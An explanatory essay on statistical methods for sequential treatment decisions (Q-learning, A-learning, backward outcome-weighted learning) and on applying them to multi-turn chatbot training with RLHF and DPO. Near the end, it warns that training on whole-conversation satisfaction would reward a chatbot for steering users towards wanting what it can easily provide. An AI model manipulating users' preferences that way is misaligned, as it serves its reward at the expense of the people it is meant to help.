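*Q-learning* carries out backward induction with regressions. It fits a model of the final outcome at the last stage, replaces each patient's outcome with the model's prediction under the best last treatment, and regresses these predictions on the first treatment and the earlier history. Wang and Tom explain that the method can go wrong unless the models at all stages are correct, a condition that ordinary regressions often can't meet. Even if the last-stage outcome under each of two treatments is a straight-line function of a symptom score, the outcome under the better treatment can have a kink where the two lines cross. Averaging over future symptom scores turns the kinked line into a curve that a linear first-stage model can't fit.

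*A-learning* (advantage learning) models only the difference in outcomes between treatments. For example, a patient who did not respond to psychotherapy might continue with it and score 2. Q-learning would replace the 2 with its prediction of 7. A-learning starts from the actual score and adds the 4 points that such patients gain on average from the drug, which gives 6. It therefore doesn't need to predict how well the patient would do without the drug.

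*Backward outcome-weighted learning* extends single-stage outcome weighting to multiple stages. It trains a classifier for the last stage, then works backward, training each earlier classifier only on patients whose later treatments matched the rules already learned. Each patient's weight is the outcome divided by the product of the propensities. The first-stage analysis would exclude the patient who scored 2, because the learned rule adds the drug.

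| Method | What must be right |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The model of the average outcome at every stage |
| A-learning | The model of treatment differences, and either the propensities or the model of outcomes without treatment |
| Backward outcome-weighted learning | The propensities, and a class of rules that includes the best one |

The propensities are known in a SMART, which favours the last two methods. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a risk limit at each stage to backward weighted learning, so a low risk later can't offset a high risk of an acute adverse event now.

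Wang and Tom compared several methods in a simulation of HIV treatment with two decisions. The best regime treated patients whose count of CD4 immune cells was below 250 at the first decision and below 360 at the second. With 1,000 patients, A-learning's average thresholds were 249 and 359, and its regimes were correct at both decisions for 98.4% of new patients. Q-learning used a wrong model of outcomes without treatment. Its average thresholds were 199 and 319, and its regimes were correct at both decisions for 92.1%. A-learning had correct models of the treatment differences and propensities, so the simulation shows the effect of one kind of error, not how often each method fails. Q-learning's mistakes also reduced welfare only slightly, because patients near a threshold do about equally well with or without treatment.

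### When two treatments are nearly equal

Near ties between treatments do little harm to the policy but make it hard to calculate confidence intervals. Suppose two second-stage treatments are equally good, and a trial estimates each one's average outcome independently with a standard error of 1. The higher of the two estimates exceeds the true average by 0.56 on average. Backward induction carries this error into the first stage, where it inflates the estimated value of any first treatment that leads to such a tie.

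A larger trial doesn't solve the problem, because quadrupling the number of patients halves both the bias and the standard error, so an ordinary confidence interval remains off-centre by the same proportion of its width. The bias disappears if one treatment is clearly better, but the analyst doesn't know in advance whether this is so. *Penalized Q-Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2011) compares ten methods by how often their intervals contain the true value.

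The paper illustrates its method with STAR*D, a large American trial that moved depressed patients to a new level of treatment if the previous one had not worked well enough. Its analysis covers only the 112 patients whom the trial randomised first to bupropion or sertraline and then, after an unsatisfactory response, to mirtazapine or nortriptyline. That is an average of 28 patients for each of the four sequences.

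Different methods can also produce different treatment advice from the same trial. Wang and Tom analysed STAR*D to study when doctors should augment a treatment instead of switching to another. In the first-stage rule, Q-learning and A-learning gave recent change in symptoms a negative coefficient, while a doubly robust search over simple rules gave it a positive one. A tree-based method recommended augmentation for everyone.

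### Outcomes in order of priority

Treatments often affect several outcomes, and doctors may be able to rank these by importance but not put weights on them. Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, define the best regime for this case. They first keep the regimes that come within a small tolerance of the best possible result on the most important outcome. From these, they keep the ones that also come close to the best possible result on the second outcome, and so on. If none of the remaining regimes comes close enough on the next outcome, they choose the one that does best on it. If some regimes pass every step, they choose the one among them that does best on the most important outcome.

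For example, suppose regimes A, B and C achieve 90%, 88% and 80% on the first outcome and 5%, 12% and 20% on the second, with a tolerance of 5 points. Only C comes close to the best on the second outcome, but it fails the first test, which A and B pass. The method chooses B, which is 2 points worse than A on the first outcome but 7 points better on the second.

Duke and colleagues applied this definition to a SMART of online HIV-prevention programmes for adolescent men who have sex with men. The analysis included 1,024 participants. Those who did not respond to an introductory course entered one of two programmes at random, and the trial randomised them again if that programme did not work. They learned the regimes on half the data and evaluated them on the other half.

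| Regime | No recent condomless sex with a casual partner | Recent HIV test | Confidence in using condoms (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in order of priority | 91% | 9% | 0.79 |
| Best for avoiding condomless sex | 91% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Best for testing | 78% | 13% | 0.73 |
| Best for confidence | 80% | 8% | 0.80 |
| Four fixed sequences in the trial | 79–83% | 5–10% | 0.72–0.74 |

The prioritised regime matches the best result on the first outcome, and it does better on the other two than the regime that considers only the first. Duke and colleagues say that it is never significantly worse than another regime on any outcome. The testing figures cast doubt on this, since the gap between 9% and 13% is more than two standard errors, assuming the estimates are independent, though it is still within the 5-point tolerance.

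Another approach compares patients in pairs, starting with the most important outcome and moving to the next if they tie. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) defines the *net benefit* of a treatment as wins minus losses, divided by the number of pairs. *Optimal treatment regimes for the net benefit of a treatment* (2025) uses such comparisons to build rules for a single decision. In a trial with a few distinct groups, the rule treats each group whose net benefit is positive.

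Duke and colleagues decided against defining the best regime by pairwise comparisons, because these can be circular. Suppose one regime produces outcomes of 2, 4 and 9 equally often, a second produces 1, 6 and 8, and a third produces 3, 5 and 7. All three average 5, but the first beats the second in five of nine pairs of outcomes, the second beats the third in five of nine, and the third beats the first in five of nine. Win rates between language models can be circular in the same way, even if all raters have identical tastes.

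### Preferences from questionnaires

If patients value outcomes differently, the regime can weight the outcomes by each patient's preferences. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) infers these weights from questionnaires and satisfaction ratings, then applies Q-learning to the weighted sum of outcomes. Suppose one treatment gives a patient expected scores of 7 for physical function and 4 for pain relief, and another gives 5 and 8. A patient with weights of 0.7 on function and 0.3 on pain relief should get the first treatment (6.1 against 5.9), and one with equal weights should get the second (6.5 against 5.5).

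The method estimates the weights and the outcomes separately and multiplies them. It assumes that the recorded history, including the questionnaires, captures every way a patient's preferences influence treatment and health. This assumption fails if, for example, patients who care most about function also exercise more and nobody records this.

Zitovsky and colleagues simulated a two-stage trial for chronic back pain. The table shows the average gain in preference-weighted outcome over the trial's treatment assignments, on a scale from 0 to 10.

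| Method | 300 patients | 600 patients | 1,200 patients | 4,800 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences known | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.303 |
| Latent utility Q-learning | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.288 |
| Plain average of the outcomes | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.180 | 0.277 |
| Final satisfaction rating only | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.153 | 0.341 |

Inferring preferences gained only about 0.01 points over giving everyone equal weights. In the largest sample, maximising final satisfaction did best, even better than the version that was given the true preferences, so errors in the fitted outcome models may have mattered more than errors in the preferences. But in a second simulation with 600 patients, the gain from maximising final satisfaction fell from 0.67 with two stages to 0.51 with eight, while the gain from latent utility Q-learning rose from 1.17 to 1.25. This is a reason to be cautious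 about training a chatbot on one rating at the end of a long conversation.

Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning*, let patients' preferences change between stages. Their method estimates how much each patient cares about efficacy relative to side effects, weights the two outcomes accordingly, and learns a decision tree for each stage by backward induction. The method is doubly robust, which protects it against errors in either the propensities or the outcome model, but not against wrong estimates of preferences.

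They tested the method only in simulations. With one decision, two treatments and 300 patients, it chose the right treatment for 87.1% of patients, compared with 70.6% for an earlier preference-based method that used linear models. The true rule was itself a tree, which favoured the new method. With two decisions, three treatments at each and 1,000 patients, guessing would get both decisions right for 11% of patients. The new method did so for 90–92% when the true rules were trees and 82–83% when they weren't.

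In the two-stage simulations, the first treatment's results also shaped what patients wanted at the second stage. A regime that maximises the total can then score higher by making patients want whatever is easy to provide. Training a chatbot on satisfaction over a whole conversation would likewise reward it for steering users towards wanting what it can easily provide.

### From tokens to turns

A language model also makes a sequence of decisions within one answer, because it chooses one token at a time. But it knows what follows each choice, namely the old text plus the new token, and a single rating covers the whole answer. The answer can therefore count as one action. Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and let Z(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's ways of completing it. Backward induction then gives token t the probability

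π*(t | s) = ref(t | s) · Z(s, t) / Z(s)

Multiplying these probabilities over all tokens gives the RLHF solution for the whole answer, so treating the tokens as separate decisions leads to the same policy. This no longer holds if the model searches the web or runs code partway through, because the results can't be known in advance.

A user's reply is uncertain in the same way. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. If the chatbot answers at once, the conversation has an average benefit of 6. If it first asks what the user meant, the benefit is 7 if the user replies and 0 if the user leaves. Asking is better only if more than about 86% of users reply. Someone who rates only the first turn can't tell which choice is better, and neither can a developer who hasn't observed how often users reply.

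Rating whole conversations helps, but it isn't enough for DPO. Suppose 80% of users reply, so that asking has an average benefit of 5.6 and answering at once is better. Raters who compare finished conversations by the Bradley-Terry model prefer 7 to 6 in 73% of cases and almost never prefer 0 to 6. The conversations that start with a question therefore win 59% of comparisons, and DPO teaches the model to ask. For a conversation with two model turns, the exact solution satisfies

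β · (sum of log(π*/ref) over both turns) = r − V₁(x) − [ V₂(h₂) − E[V₂(H₂) | x, a₁] ]

where a₁ is the model's first message and V₁ and V₂ are the best achievable values, net of the KL penalty, before each of its turns. V₁(x) cancels when two conversations start from the same prompt. The term in square brackets doesn't cancel, because it measures how much better or worse the user's reply was than the model could have expected. DPO leaves this term out and attributes the user's contribution to the model.

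Wang and Tom give the clinical counterpart, which Murphy derived. A patient's expected outcome, given the full history, equals the average outcome under the best regime, plus luck in how the patient's condition developed, minus the regret from each decision. A good method has to separate luck from regret. The two-step RLHF pipeline can do this in the chatbot example. A reward model fitted to complete conversations recovers the differences between 7, 6 and 0. Reinforcement learning then averages over users' replies and correctly selects answering at once. This average depends on the sizes of the differences, so the link function has to be correct.

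### Training on whole conversations

Two projects from 2025 trained models to consider more than the next turn. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a candidate reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, with a language model playing the user. The reward depends on the results of these simulated conversations instead of the reply's immediate impression. On three kinds of task, including writing documents, the trained models performed 18.5% better on average than the baselines, and language-model judges rated them 46.3% higher for interactivity. In a study with 201 people, the method increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%.

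*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to A-learning. It trains a second model to estimate the advantage of each turn, using pairs of complete conversations about the same programming or design task. During training, this model is given the reference solution, but the chatbot is not. The second model can therefore better predict the simulated partner's replies, so luck should distort its estimates less. Success and win rates were 6 percentage points higher than with other multi-turn methods.

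Both projects support the warning against judging each turn alone, but both used simulated users in training, so their rewards are accurate only if real people would reply as the simulated users did. In the ambiguous-question example, if the simulated user always replies, asking appears to be worth 7, when its true value is 5.6. CollabLLM's study with real people is therefore stronger evidence than the simulated scores, though it measured satisfaction and time, which are only surrogates for long-run benefit.

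### A SMART for chatbots

Developers could learn from real conversations instead. A chatbot that samples its replies already randomises at every turn, so sequential randomisation holds if the log contains everything the model saw. Some interfaces break this randomisation. PRISM, for example, continued each conversation with the model that the participant had scored highest, so later turns reflect the participant's tastes as well as chance. A developer could avoid this by continuing with a response chosen at random.

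Ordinary sampling may still produce too few examples of a useful but unusual strategy. A developer could fix this by randomising among a few broad strategies at each turn, such as answering, asking a question or suggesting an expert. The developer would then record, days later, whether the user's problem was solved. Developers seldom run such trials, although they have far more cases than doctors do. With an even split between two strategies at each of five turns, about 3,125 of 100,000 conversations would follow any given regime, compared with about 31 patients in a clinical trial of 1,000 with the same design.

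Conversations also differ from the trials that the theory describes. Wang and Tom assume that everyone has the same decision points and that nobody drops out, but users leave whenever they like, often because the chatbot hasn't helped them. Analysing only the conversations that reach the fifth turn would favour strategies that drive dissatisfied users away early. The developer has to count leaving as an outcome and try to find out what happened to those users.

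The hardest part to transfer is the model for each stage. A clinic can summarise a patient's history with a few symptom scores, but two long conversations almost never have the same text. A developer must assume that some set of features captures everything in the history that affects both the next reply and the final benefit. If the features leave out a user's growing frustration, the estimated value of asking another question will be too high, and backward induction will carry that error into every earlier turn. Even a perfectly randomised trial wouldn't remove the need for this assumption, because the developer still has to predict what will happen after histories that no earlier user produced.
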